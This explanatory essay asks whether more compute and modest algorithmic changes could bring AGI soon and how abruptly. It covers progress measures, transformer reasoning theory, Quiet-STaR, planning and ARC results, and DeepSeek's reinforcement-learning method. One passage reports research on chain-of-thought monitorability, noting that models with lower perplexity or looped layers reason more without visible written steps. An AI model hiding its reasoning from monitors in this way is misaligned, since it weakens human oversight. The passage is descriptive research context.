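# Could more computing power and modest algorithmic changes produce AGI soon, and how suddenly?

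## What is the claim, and how is AI progress measured?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work that skilled people do. The closest systems today are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. Some researchers expect more computing power and modest improvements to turn language models into AGI. Others expect many small gains to add up slowly, expect a shortage of computing power or data, or think that general intelligence needs a different kind of learning. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the news site Transformer, finds little hard evidence that making models bigger will stop working soon, though the researchers in its title are investing in other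 methods.

Stewy Slocum briefly made the case for scaling plus modest changes in a comment on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax published on the online forum LessWrong on 24 June 2024. Slocum wrote that researchers had not really explored small variations on current language models, meaning changes to the design of the network and to what its training rewards. Slocum thought the "bugs" in the models' behaviour could quite likely be fixed with "manageable algorithmic changes + a few OOMs more of compute" (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). If such changes made a big difference, capabilities could change "quite rapidly" once people worked out how to implement them. Slocum cited theoretical papers on which problems a language model can solve with and without written intermediate steps.

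In the essay Slocum was commenting on, eggsyntax asked whether language models can reason in general, meaning think carefully, step by step, in situations they have not met before. If they cannot, eggsyntax argued, AGI is at least one significant breakthrough away, and nobody can forecast the date of that breakthrough by extending past trends. Slocum replied, in effect, that the missing advance might be a modest one. eggsyntax found this plausible but pointed out that a great many papers had already claimed improvements to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, and that developers had not adopted them. People outside the large companies could not easily tell whether the ideas had failed or nobody had paid to try them at scale.

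Slocum's view derives from an older, stronger one. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model 117 times larger than its predecessor. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern took its success as evidence for a strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have a design that scales, they can train ever larger networks on varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well at the task. Gwern contrasted this with a weak version, which he attributed to the AI company DeepMind, in which people must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece and then enlarge each one. Slocum's position is between the two, but nearer the strong version. Gwern expected more from GPT-3's successors partly because he considered its design obsolete and flawed. He acknowledged that training might need more text than exists or an impossible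 increase in scale, and that the design might be unable to learn abstraction at any size. He thought GPT-3 had largely answered these doubts, but critics of scaling still raise versions of all of them.

### Four claims in one

Slocum's few sentences contain four claims, and each can be true while the others are false:

- The paradigm is under-explored: researchers have tried few of the small variations on language models that might matter.
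- The failures are repairable: what models get wrong comes from faults in a sound method, and modest changes can remove them.
- A few orders of magnitude suffice: with those changes, perhaps 100 to 10,000 times more computing power would produce AGI.
- The gains would be abrupt: ability would rise quickly once someone found the right changes.

Many variations could be untried and nearly all of them useless, which is roughly the worry behind eggsyntax's remark about unadopted papers. Whether the current method can be repaired depends partly on what counts as a repair rather than an invention. eggsyntax had classed changes like Slocum's as "breakthrough needed", so two people could agree on every technical fact and still disagree about whether the current method had been enough.

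The claim about orders of magnitude (OOMs) needs a starting point. Gwern gives GPT-3's training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is the work of a machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second for 3,640 days. The total is about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or FLOP. Three orders of magnitude more is 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Slocum was counting from the models of 2024, which had already used far more compute than GPT-3, so the same "few OOMs" lead to a much higher total. The claim could also be true but of little use if nobody can afford or power the machines.

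Abruptness is the loosest of the four. Slocum made it conditional on the changes making "a big difference", and with that condition it is hard to deny. The substantive prediction is that a few changes will matter a great deal, rather than a long series of repairs adding a few per cent each. A sceptic about language models could make the same prediction, expecting the sudden rise to come from an entirely new kind of learning, and someone who agrees with Slocum about everything else could reject it.

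### What counts as AGI

The answer also depends on how AGI is defined. The machine learning researcher Alex Irpan (2024) defines it as a system that "matches or exceeds humans at almost all (95%+) economically valuable work". Irpan adds that AI could meet this definition by doing either all the work of 95% of people or 95% of everyone's work. The first would leave 5% of workers with their jobs unchanged, while the second would leave everyone with a small part of their job. Read literally, the definition also includes plumbing and nursing, so AGI would have to wait for capable robots, which a definition limited to mental work would not require.

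Other people care less about how much work a system can do than about how it does it. François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC visual puzzles, uses "intelligence" mainly to mean the ability to handle novelty, as eggsyntax notes. A model that did most office work by drawing on its vast store of examples, but failed on truly new problems, would not qualify by that standard, though it might by Irpan's.

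Any definition of AGI with a threshold can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose the share of human work that AI can do rises by five percentage points every year. If the threshold is 95%, AGI arrives on the day the share passes it, even though progress was no faster that year than before. To find out whether progress is abrupt, one has to measure ability along the way.

### How a language model is trained

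A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers (GPT-3 had 175 billion). In pretraining, the first stage, the network processes text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over an enormous body of text.

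According to Gwern, such a model first learns letter frequencies, which reduces its error from 8 bits per character to about 5. It then learns spelling, then which words tend to occur together, then grammar. Later improvements, such as remembering that a character in a story has died, barely reduce the average error. Even always matching pronouns to names, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", would reduce it by less than 0.02 bits per character. Gwern concludes that the last small reductions in error require most of what people call intelligence, though he admits that this argument had long struck him as too much like a magic trick. The argument concerns what perfect prediction would require and leaves open whether training will achieve it.

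Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Developers then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a problem, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. RL is easiest to apply when a computer can check the result, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a test. Developers have relied on it heavily to train "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

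What each stage contributes to a model's ability matters for Slocum's picture of bugs in a sound machine. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies knowledge, later training lets the model get at it, and the harness, the software that surrounds the model and connects it to tools, lets the model apply it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives pretraining more weight. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many other techniques mostly make use of intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. If that is right, a fairly small change after pretraining can release ability the model already had, as one would expect if the fault were repairable. It would also mean that such repairs eventually stop producing gains unless the predictor itself keeps improving.

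Better methods and more hardware can substitute for each other, and researchers combine them in one quantity called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains its next model with ten times as many operations, and uses a method that needs only a fifth of the operations for the same performance, effective compute rises by a factor of 50. That is 1.7 orders of magnitude, of which hardware supplied 1.0 and the method 0.7. This calculation assumes that the method saves the same fraction of operations at every scale. Effective compute is also a poor measure of changes that let a model do something the old method could not have achieved with any realistic amount of extra computing power. Slocum's "manageable changes" could be of this kind, or they could be changes that reduce the computing power needed for the same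 performance.

### Three measures of progress

Pretraining loss is the average error in predicting unseen text, and lower is better. To calculate it, take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. Raschka illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". With invented probabilities for two models, and each word treated as one token, the sum looks like this:

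| Text so far | Next token | Model A: probability | Model A: error | Model B: probability | Model B: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| I really | like | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Average (the loss) | | | 2.00 | | 1.77 |

Model B differs only in that it assigns "chocolate" twice the probability, and its loss is 0.23 lower. The loss is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, about 7.4 for model A and 5.8 for model B. It can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, on average.

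In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. These differences are easier to grasp as probabilities. The typical probability given to the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

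Loss measures prediction, and a model can predict code well without being able to finish a programming job. Raschka makes this point, but finds it striking how closely the published figures follow the models' apparent usefulness. A loss measured right after pretraining also excludes any later gains from RL and tools. Loss is specific to the text it is measured on, so a better score on OpenAI's code need not mean a better grasp of medicine.

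The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, measures what finished models can do. It combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, into a single score. The statistical method comes from exam scoring, where passing a hard paper should earn more credit than passing an easy one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a companion index in mathematics, in which the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is σ(*a<sub>j</sub>*(*θ<sub>i</sub>* − *b<sub>j</sub>*)). *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. That chance rises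 to 73% if the model's ability is one unit higher, and to 88% if it is two units higher. Epoch AI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once, then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) gets 130 and GPT-5 (2025) gets 150.

This makes it possible to compare models that were never run on the same tests. But the formula sets the units, so the step from 130 to 140 may not be as large in practice as the step from 140 to 150. The score also depends on which skills people have built benchmarks for. And it is imprecise enough that a three-point gap between neighbouring models is weak evidence of a difference in capability. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, at 154.7, with a range of 152.2 to 161.4, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released three months later, at 157.9, with a range of 155.4 to 165.5.

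METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a more tangible unit, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes on 50% of attempts. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long skilled people take on each. It then has the model attempt them all, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's David Rein explains the method in episode *47* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, using the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That is how long the tasks take people, and the model itself may finish them in minutes.

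Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most jobs, and a model is dependable only on tasks much shorter than its horizon. Results on software tasks may also overstate how well models do other work, since RL works well where a computer can check the answer. Even in software, automatic checks can be too lenient. METR's *Notes* for March 2026 describe a study which found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written bug fixes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

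### Jumps and accelerations

"Capabilities could change quickly" can mean two things. A jump is a one-time gain worth a year or more of progress at the earlier rate, after which the old rate resumes. An acceleration is a lasting increase in the rate itself. Suppose a model's score has been rising by 10 points a year, and something happens after year 1:

| Year | Steady progress | Jump | Acceleration |
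|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 130 | 130 |
| 3 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| 4 | 140 | 150 | 170 |

At the end of year 2, the jump and the acceleration are indistinguishable. By year 4 they are 20 points apart, and the gap keeps growing. Slocum's wording fits either column, though repairing a fault most naturally produces a jump, because a fault can be repaired only once. A lasting acceleration needs a continuing source of gains. The two can also occur together. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-time rise and a trend two to three times faster on several measures, most clearly in mathematics and programming.

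Whether progress appears to be accelerating depends on the choice of scale as much as the data. A time horizon that goes from one hour to two, then four, then eight, gains more hours at each step, but its rate of doubling stays the same. Researchers therefore usually plot horizons on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling is a straight line and counts as steady progress. On this scale, acceleration means that the doublings come faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong analysis, reports such an acceleration for models since 2024, with horizons doubling about every 3.5 months, compared with METR's earlier estimate of seven months.

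Smooth progress can feel sudden to users for a similar reason. eggsyntax relays an argument from the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken about tasks with many steps. A model that fails at 5% of steps and cannot recover from mistakes will complete a 15-step task only 46% of the time. If its failure rate falls to 1%, it will succeed 86% of the time. Users see a tool that failed more often than not become one that usually works, though each step has improved by only four percentage points.

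## Why might reasoning failures be repairable faults and not fixed limits?

Slocum's word "bugs" fits if models fail at reasoning because of how people train and run them, and small changes to either would let them succeed. Theorists have made part of this case precise. A transformer that must answer immediately has trouble with problems that need many steps, each depending on earlier ones, but the same network can in principle solve far more of these problems if it can write down intermediate results.

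A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then processes each position separately. Training is fast because each layer processes all positions at the same time. But the number of layers is fixed, so a model with 64 layers does 64 rounds of processing before it chooses its next token, whether the question is trivial or needs a long calculation. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that even the best models cannot solve a complex problem in one pass through the layers, so they write down their working, much as a person does.

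Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and a model has to give their order after a list of swaps. Swapping the cups in places 1 and 2 turns ABCDE into BACDE, and swapping places 2 and 3 then gives BCADE. Doing the same two swaps in the opposite order would give CABDE, so the sequence matters. The obvious method is to make one swap at a time. If each layer made one swap, a 64-layer network could not finish a list of 100.

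### How transformers take shortcuts

A network can use a less obvious method. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks like the cups, in which a system has a limited number of possible states and each input changes the state by a fixed rule. Five cups, for example, have 120 possible orders. The paper defines a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input.

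A network can always take a shortcut by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, because two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement. Take the list 1–2, 2–3, 3–5, 1–4, where the numbers are places in the row. In the first round, the network merges 1–2 and 2–3 into one rule, which moves the cup in place 1 to place 3 and the cups in places 2 and 3 one place left. At the same time, it merges 3–5 and 1–4 into another rule. In the second round, it merges the two rules, which gives the final order, DCEBA. Four swaps need two rounds, 100 need seven, and 1,000 need ten. Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can follow any task of this type with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, and without becoming unreasonably wide.

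With two cups, the network can do even better, because the final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even (its parity). If the input is a list of "swap" and "leave", one layer is enough. Its attention counts all the swaps at once, and its small network converts the count into "odd" or "even", without tracking the order of the cups along the way. Liu and colleagues used a 1965 theorem about how such systems break down into simpler ones to show that many tasks reduce to counters like this one and simple memory units. For these tasks, the number of layers need not grow with the input, although the network may have to be very wide.

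This method still works for three or four cups, but not for five. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width cannot track five cups through lists of every length unless two classes of problem, TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup>, are the same. TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if their components can take majority votes. NC<sup>1</sup> contains the problems that circuits of simpler components can solve if the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most theorists assume that the two classes differ.

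This limit is real, but looser than "64 layers, 64 steps" suggests. If each round of merging took two layers, 64 layers would allow 32 rounds, enough in principle for about four billion swaps. For inputs of ordinary length, the method the network learns matters more than this limit.

Liu and colleagues tested that by training small transformers, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 tasks. The inputs were random sequences of 100 symbols. Each network trained on at most a million of them, a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it could not memorise the answers. On every task, including the five-cup one, the best of 20 training runs scored above 99% on new sequences of the same kind. More complex tasks needed more layers. Training was erratic, and some networks got worse as it went on.

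The researchers then varied the proportion of "swap" inputs in the parity task, which had averaged half in training. Accuracy fell as the proportion moved away from half, as one would expect of a network that counts. A random list of 100 inputs rarely has fewer than 35 or more than 65 swaps, so the network has had almost no practice in telling whether 80 is odd or even. Accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and updates a running state, stayed at 100% on both tests. It also did better when the training data left out most of the intermediate states.

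So the transformers had found a method that worked on familiar inputs and failed on unusual ones, which is close to what programmers call a bug. Liu and colleagues repaired it by training transformers to write down the state after each input and biasing their attention towards recent tokens. These networks kept perfect accuracy on the unusual proportions and the longer sequences. The experiment shows that such a fault can exist and that a modest change can remove it, but it used small networks on artificial tasks, so large models' failures may have a different cause.

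### What written steps add

With the running order written down, the five-cup problem looks like this:

| Swap places | Order the model writes |
|---|---|
| Start | ABCDE |
| 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| 2 and 3 | BCADE |
| 3 and 5 | BCEDA |
| 1 and 4 | DCEBA |

The model needs only the line above and the next swap to write each line. Every new token also gives it another pass through all its layers, so the network no longer has to be deeper to handle a longer list.

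Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from such notes. The answer depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, *n*:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve | Five cups, *n* swaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> | Not for every *n*, if TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ |
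| About log *n* | Only problems in L, which need very little working memory | Unsettled, with no known benefit |
| About *n* | All tasks with a fixed number of states, and anything a Turing machine does in about *n* steps | Yes |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P | Yes |

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. L is the class of problems a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. P is the class of problems it can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of that length. Theorists often treat P as a rough definition of what computers can solve efficiently.

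For 1,000 swaps, a logarithmic number of steps is about ten, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any reasoning problem that so few steps would help with. A linear number is about 1,000, which lets the model write out the new order after each swap. Some problems may need more steps. For example, the method they describe for finding out whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> written steps, or a million for an input of 1,000 tokens.

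Merrill and Sabharwal proved the linear result by designing a suitable network. At each step, the network takes the last state it wrote, uses attention to find the next input, and looks up the new state in a table stored in its weights. For five cups, the table would have 1,200 entries, one for each combination of the 120 orders and ten possible swaps. Finding the right input is the hard part, because attention produces averages, which turn a position into a fraction whose denominator keeps changing. They used the network's normalisation step, which rescales its numbers, to cancel the denominator, so that two positions match only if they are equal. To imitate a Turing machine, the network writes down each change to the machine's memory, and later finds the current contents of a location by looking up the most recent change there.

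These results all assume that the network stores numbers with a precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The positive results also assume that each attention unit divides its attention equally among the tokens it selects and ignores all others, that no position attends to itself, and that each layer can select part of its input before normalising it, which standard transformers do not do. The negative results do not need these extra assumptions, but most of them rely on conjectures such as TC<sup>0</sup> being different from NC<sup>1</sup>. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) explains that Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for networks with fixed precision. They found that written steps let a transformer with few layers solve inherently sequential problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

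### Quiet-STaR: training a model to think between words

The theory says nothing about how a model would learn to write useful notes. An earlier method, STaR, had a model write reasoning for questions with known answers, and trained it on the reasoning that led to correct ones. That required suitable sets of questions. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, tried to teach the same habit from ordinary web pages, using Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion adjustable numbers. Their method has three steps:

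1. Think. After every token in a passage, the model generates several short "thoughts", with special markers at the start and end. It does this for all positions in parallel, since generating the thoughts one position at a time would be far too slow.
2. Talk. The model predicts the text that follows, once with the thought and once without. A small added network decides how much weight each prediction gets. This matters early on, when the thoughts are poor and would otherwise make the predictions worse.
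3. Learn. Training makes a thought more likely if it helped to predict the real continuation better than the other thoughts at the same position did.

The reward for a thought is log *p* − log *p̄*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the real next few tokens after that thought, and *p̄* is the average of that probability over all thoughts at that position. Suppose two thoughts lead to probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10. The average is 0.20, so the first thought's reward is log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, and the second's is about −0.69. The researchers dropped negative rewards because training was more stable without them. Looking several tokens ahead also helped, since a useful thought may help the model predict the gist of a sentence without helping it predict the next word.

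After training on mathematical web pages, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 5.9% to 10.9%. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it rose from 36.3% to 47.2%. The researchers had not trained it on either test. Longer thoughts gave larger gains, while training on more general web text gave smaller ones (to 8.1% and 42.6%). Thinking made little difference to how well the model predicted the average token, but it helped with difficult ones, such as the name of the theorem needed in a proof.

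Quiet-STaR was evidence that a model can learn to reason from ordinary text, but its score of 10.9% was still poor. In another test, on 128 of the word problems, the researchers prompted the original model to think step by step and took the most common of eight answers, which was right 40.6% of the time. Most of the improvement over 5.9% therefore came from letting the model write out its reasoning and try several times, with no new training. Adding Quiet-STaR raised the score to 47.7%, a gain of only about nine questions. The method also took a lot of computation, because the model generated many hidden tokens for each visible one and could not vary when it did so. Zelikman and colleagues tried it on only one size of model, and scores eventually fell in some of the longer training runs.

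OpenAI was already working on a related idea. According to *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), results in mid-2023 first convinced the company that it could scale up the training of models that form their own chains of thought. That work led to reasoning models.

### Being able to compute something and learning to do it

Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results show that suitable weights exist, but they note that this does not mean training will find them. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, for example, a network with enough layers to track parity learned a method that failed on unusual counts. The negative results hold however a network is trained, because training cannot teach it something that no setting of its weights can do.

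Models can also make many mistakes when reasoning in written steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested twelve models on tasks that required tracking a changing state. Without tools, their accuracy fell below 50% after 19 to 31 steps. If errors were equally likely at every step, this would imply an error rate of roughly 2 to 4% per step. On one test, PermutationProbe, models that reasoned only in writing scored 17–42%, while models that could use tools scored 76–94%. Further training on worked solutions of the ideal length added less than three percentage points, which the paper presents as evidence of an architectural limit.

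That finding is the best evidence here against an easy repair. It need not contradict Merrill and Sabharwal, because their ideal network attends only to the right tokens, while a real one also gives some weight to the wrong ones, and small errors can build up over a long text. But three points from extra training is a small gain for a supposedly shallow fault. The large gain from tools supports Slocum in a different way, since a model that cannot reliably follow 100 swaps can write a short program that does. This arguably avoids the fault without repairing it, but skilled people use computers too, and AGI is defined here by the work a system can do.

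Models can also do increasing amounts of reasoning without writing out their steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that they do this better when their pretrained base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Some changes to the architecture help too. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) also reports a strong correlation between lower perplexity and the ability to reason without written steps. Models with lower perplexity are often larger and deeper, so the correlation doesn't show whether they use each layer better or just have more layers. Either way, current models have not reached a fixed limit on how much they can do without written steps.

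Developers can also relax the limit itself. In a looped transformer, text goes through some of the layers several times before the model chooses a token. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had used this method, also known as recurrent depth, in part of its Astra model. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that effective depth matters most, so a 32-layer model looped twice is comparable to an ordinary 64-layer one. A looped network could in principle follow a longer list of swaps by looping more times, without writing anything down. But each extra loop takes time, and the loops have to run one after another, which gives up some of the speed that made transformers attractive.

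The more serious objection is that a language model might be able to solve any given problem with enough parameters, data and written steps, but still be too inefficient to become generally intelligent at an affordable price. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* illustrates this with an imaginary world in which companies spend fortunes on machines that sort lists by inserting one item at a time. Sceptics repeatedly name a length that the machines will never manage, and are wrong each time because the method works for any length. But it takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> operations, while better methods take about *n* log *n*. For a million items, that is a trillion operations against roughly 20 million. Merrill and Sabharwal express a similar reservation about their strongest result, since running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

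One reply to the essay is that people are inefficient too. They rarely come up with truly new concepts, and they do most of their important work with methods learned from others. On that view, a model with patchy reasoning could still outperform people at most tasks if its mistakes were easy enough to catch and correct.

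## Which known failures were repaired, and what did the repairs take?

In June 2024, eggsyntax looked for evidence against general reasoning in language models, and three failures stood out. The models were bad at rearranging stacks of blocks, especially when researchers disguised the problem. They struggled to plan trips and to schedule meetings around people's availability. And they solved few of Chollet's ARC-AGI visual puzzles, which smart people find reasonably easy. Three months later OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and researchers could check whether a change in training had removed any of these failures.

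### Stacking blocks

Blocksworld is a standard planning exercise. In one problem, block C sits on A, B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A correct plan has six steps: lift C off A, put it on the table, pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, and stack it on B. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same rules but changes the words, so that one object can "feast" another. This doesn't affect a program that follows the rules, but it should lower the accuracy of a model that relies on remembered examples of block stacking.

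In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave o1-preview 600 problems with three to five blocks, about a week after the model's release. They also disguised problems in a new way, using random strings of characters, in case the old disguise had leaked into the training data.

| Version of the problem | Best earlier model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Blocksworld | 62.6% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 97.8% |
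| Mystery Blocksworld | 4.3% (GPT-4) | 52.8% |
| Random strings | 0% | 37.3% |

Strange vocabulary explained only part of the earlier models' difficulty. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems when the researchers gave it a key that translated the disguised words back into ordinary ones. The three researchers had argued that language models mostly retrieve something close to what they have seen before, but they now wrote that OpenAI seemed to have trained o1 to be "an approximate reasoner".

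The repair was incomplete. On 110 plain problems that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6%. The researchers also altered 100 of the easy problems so that no plan could work. The model identified 27 of them as unsolvable but produced a full plan for 54.

Later models have fixed most of the remaining failures. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* had named GPT-5 as the model to watch, since a poor result would strengthen the sceptics' case. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) used harder tasks, from a 2023 planning competition. GPT-4.1, which does not have o1's kind of training, solved 20 of the ordinary tasks and none of those disguised with new names. GPT-5 solved 205 ordinary tasks and 152 disguised ones. Some models produced valid plans of more than 200 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro did only modestly worse on the disguised tasks than on the ordinary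 ones, though it wrote much more reasoning. In that reasoning, it often identified the familiar puzzle behind the disguise, for example by recognising the box-pushing game Sokoban from the structure alone. That could mean it was drawing on puzzles from its training, but recognising a known structure under new names is also a large part of what people mean by reasoning.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro's plans were valid and close to the shortest possible, both in Blocksworld and in a version rewritten as a graph problem. The model did somewhat worse on the graph version, probably because it had not been trained on the problem in that form.

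One set of results from 2026 is harder to interpret. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025), whose tables include more recent models, reports that GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro score 1.00 on Blocksworld when the problem is given in a formal planning language. GPT 6 Sol scores only 0.02 on Logistics, a problem about moving packages. But o1-preview had solved 94% of a different set of Logistics problems two years earlier, so the low score may not reflect a real gap. With a different prompt, GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both score zero on Blocksworld, and their rows of figures are identical to two decimal places. Two unrelated models are unlikely to fail in exactly the same way, so the answer format or the scoring may be at fault.

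### Schedules and visual puzzles

Scheduling improved much less evenly. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model than o1-preview, solved 94% of problems about fitting meetings into calendars. It also solved 96% of a set of graph-colouring problems, where neighbouring points must have different colours, compared with 16% for GPT-4. But on travel planning, which required building a three-to-seven-day itinerary from lists of flights and hotels, o1-preview scored only 10%, up from GPT-4 Turbo's 4.4%. On trips through several cities it scored 4%, below the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. A reader of eggsyntax's essay had pointed out many errors in the paper behind one of these tests, so faulty questions may explain part of the shortfall.

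An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o solved about 5% of these puzzles. In December 2024 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 had solved 75.7%, and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, but the scored puzzles were different. By the end of 2025, eggsyntax noted, Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed the 85% mark that would once have won the prize, with hardly anyone remarking on it.

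The organisers have replaced the test twice. On ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the early reasoning models' scores fell to a few per cent, but Google reported 84.6% for an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and uses small games whose rules the player must discover by playing. The leading models at the time scored below 1%, but developers have since replaced them. Low initial scores are little evidence that a failure is permanent, because the designers choose tasks that current models cannot do. The length of time that scores stay low is better evidence, and on ARC-AGI-2 they stayed low for less than a year.

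Four months after publishing *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, eggsyntax added a note at the top saying that the o1-preview results should shift opinion significantly towards language models being capable of general reasoning. After 18 months, eggsyntax wrote that essentially all of the essay's specific evidence had stopped holding for leading models within those first four months. That was too generous, given o1-preview's 4% on the trip problems and the large gap between its results on plain and disguised block problems. By late 2025, the claim was about right for block problems and ARC puzzles.

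### How the repair worked

OpenAI has kept the details of o1's training secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method in January 2025, four months after o1-preview came out. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to its pretrained model V3, mainly using checkable problems in mathematics and programming. Simple rules scored the final answers, and nothing graded the chain of thought.

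For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If right answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. Training makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. Habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result or starting again after a mistake, gradually become more common.

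If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, which helps explain why it worked on the strong pretrained models of 2024. This also fits Slocum's description of a repairable fault.

R1-Zero, the first version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, during a training stage that used no human examples of reasoning. Its chains of thought grew much longer without any instruction to write more, but they were hard to read and mixed languages. To fix that, DeepSeek made R1, which began with a few thousand readable examples and went through further rounds of training. DeepSeek had also tried two methods that were more elaborate, scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through possible continuations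 as a Go program does, but dropped both.

### What it cost

DeepSeek later put the cost of the reasoning training at $294,000, for about 147,000 chip-hours. Pretraining V3 had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours and cost $5.6 million, so the repair added roughly 5% to the cost. These figures assume a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and leave out salaries, failed experiments and earlier research. DeepSeek also had the advantage of knowing from o1 that something like this would work.

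OpenAI did not have that advantage. About a year passed between the mid-2023 results that convinced the company and the release of o1-preview. Training then grew quickly. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, OpenAI said that o3 took ten times as much training compute as o1. This figure is second-hand, and it is unclear whether it refers to all of the training or only to the reinforcement learning. If it refers only to the reinforcement learning, and that stage started small, a tenfold increase could be a modest addition to the total.

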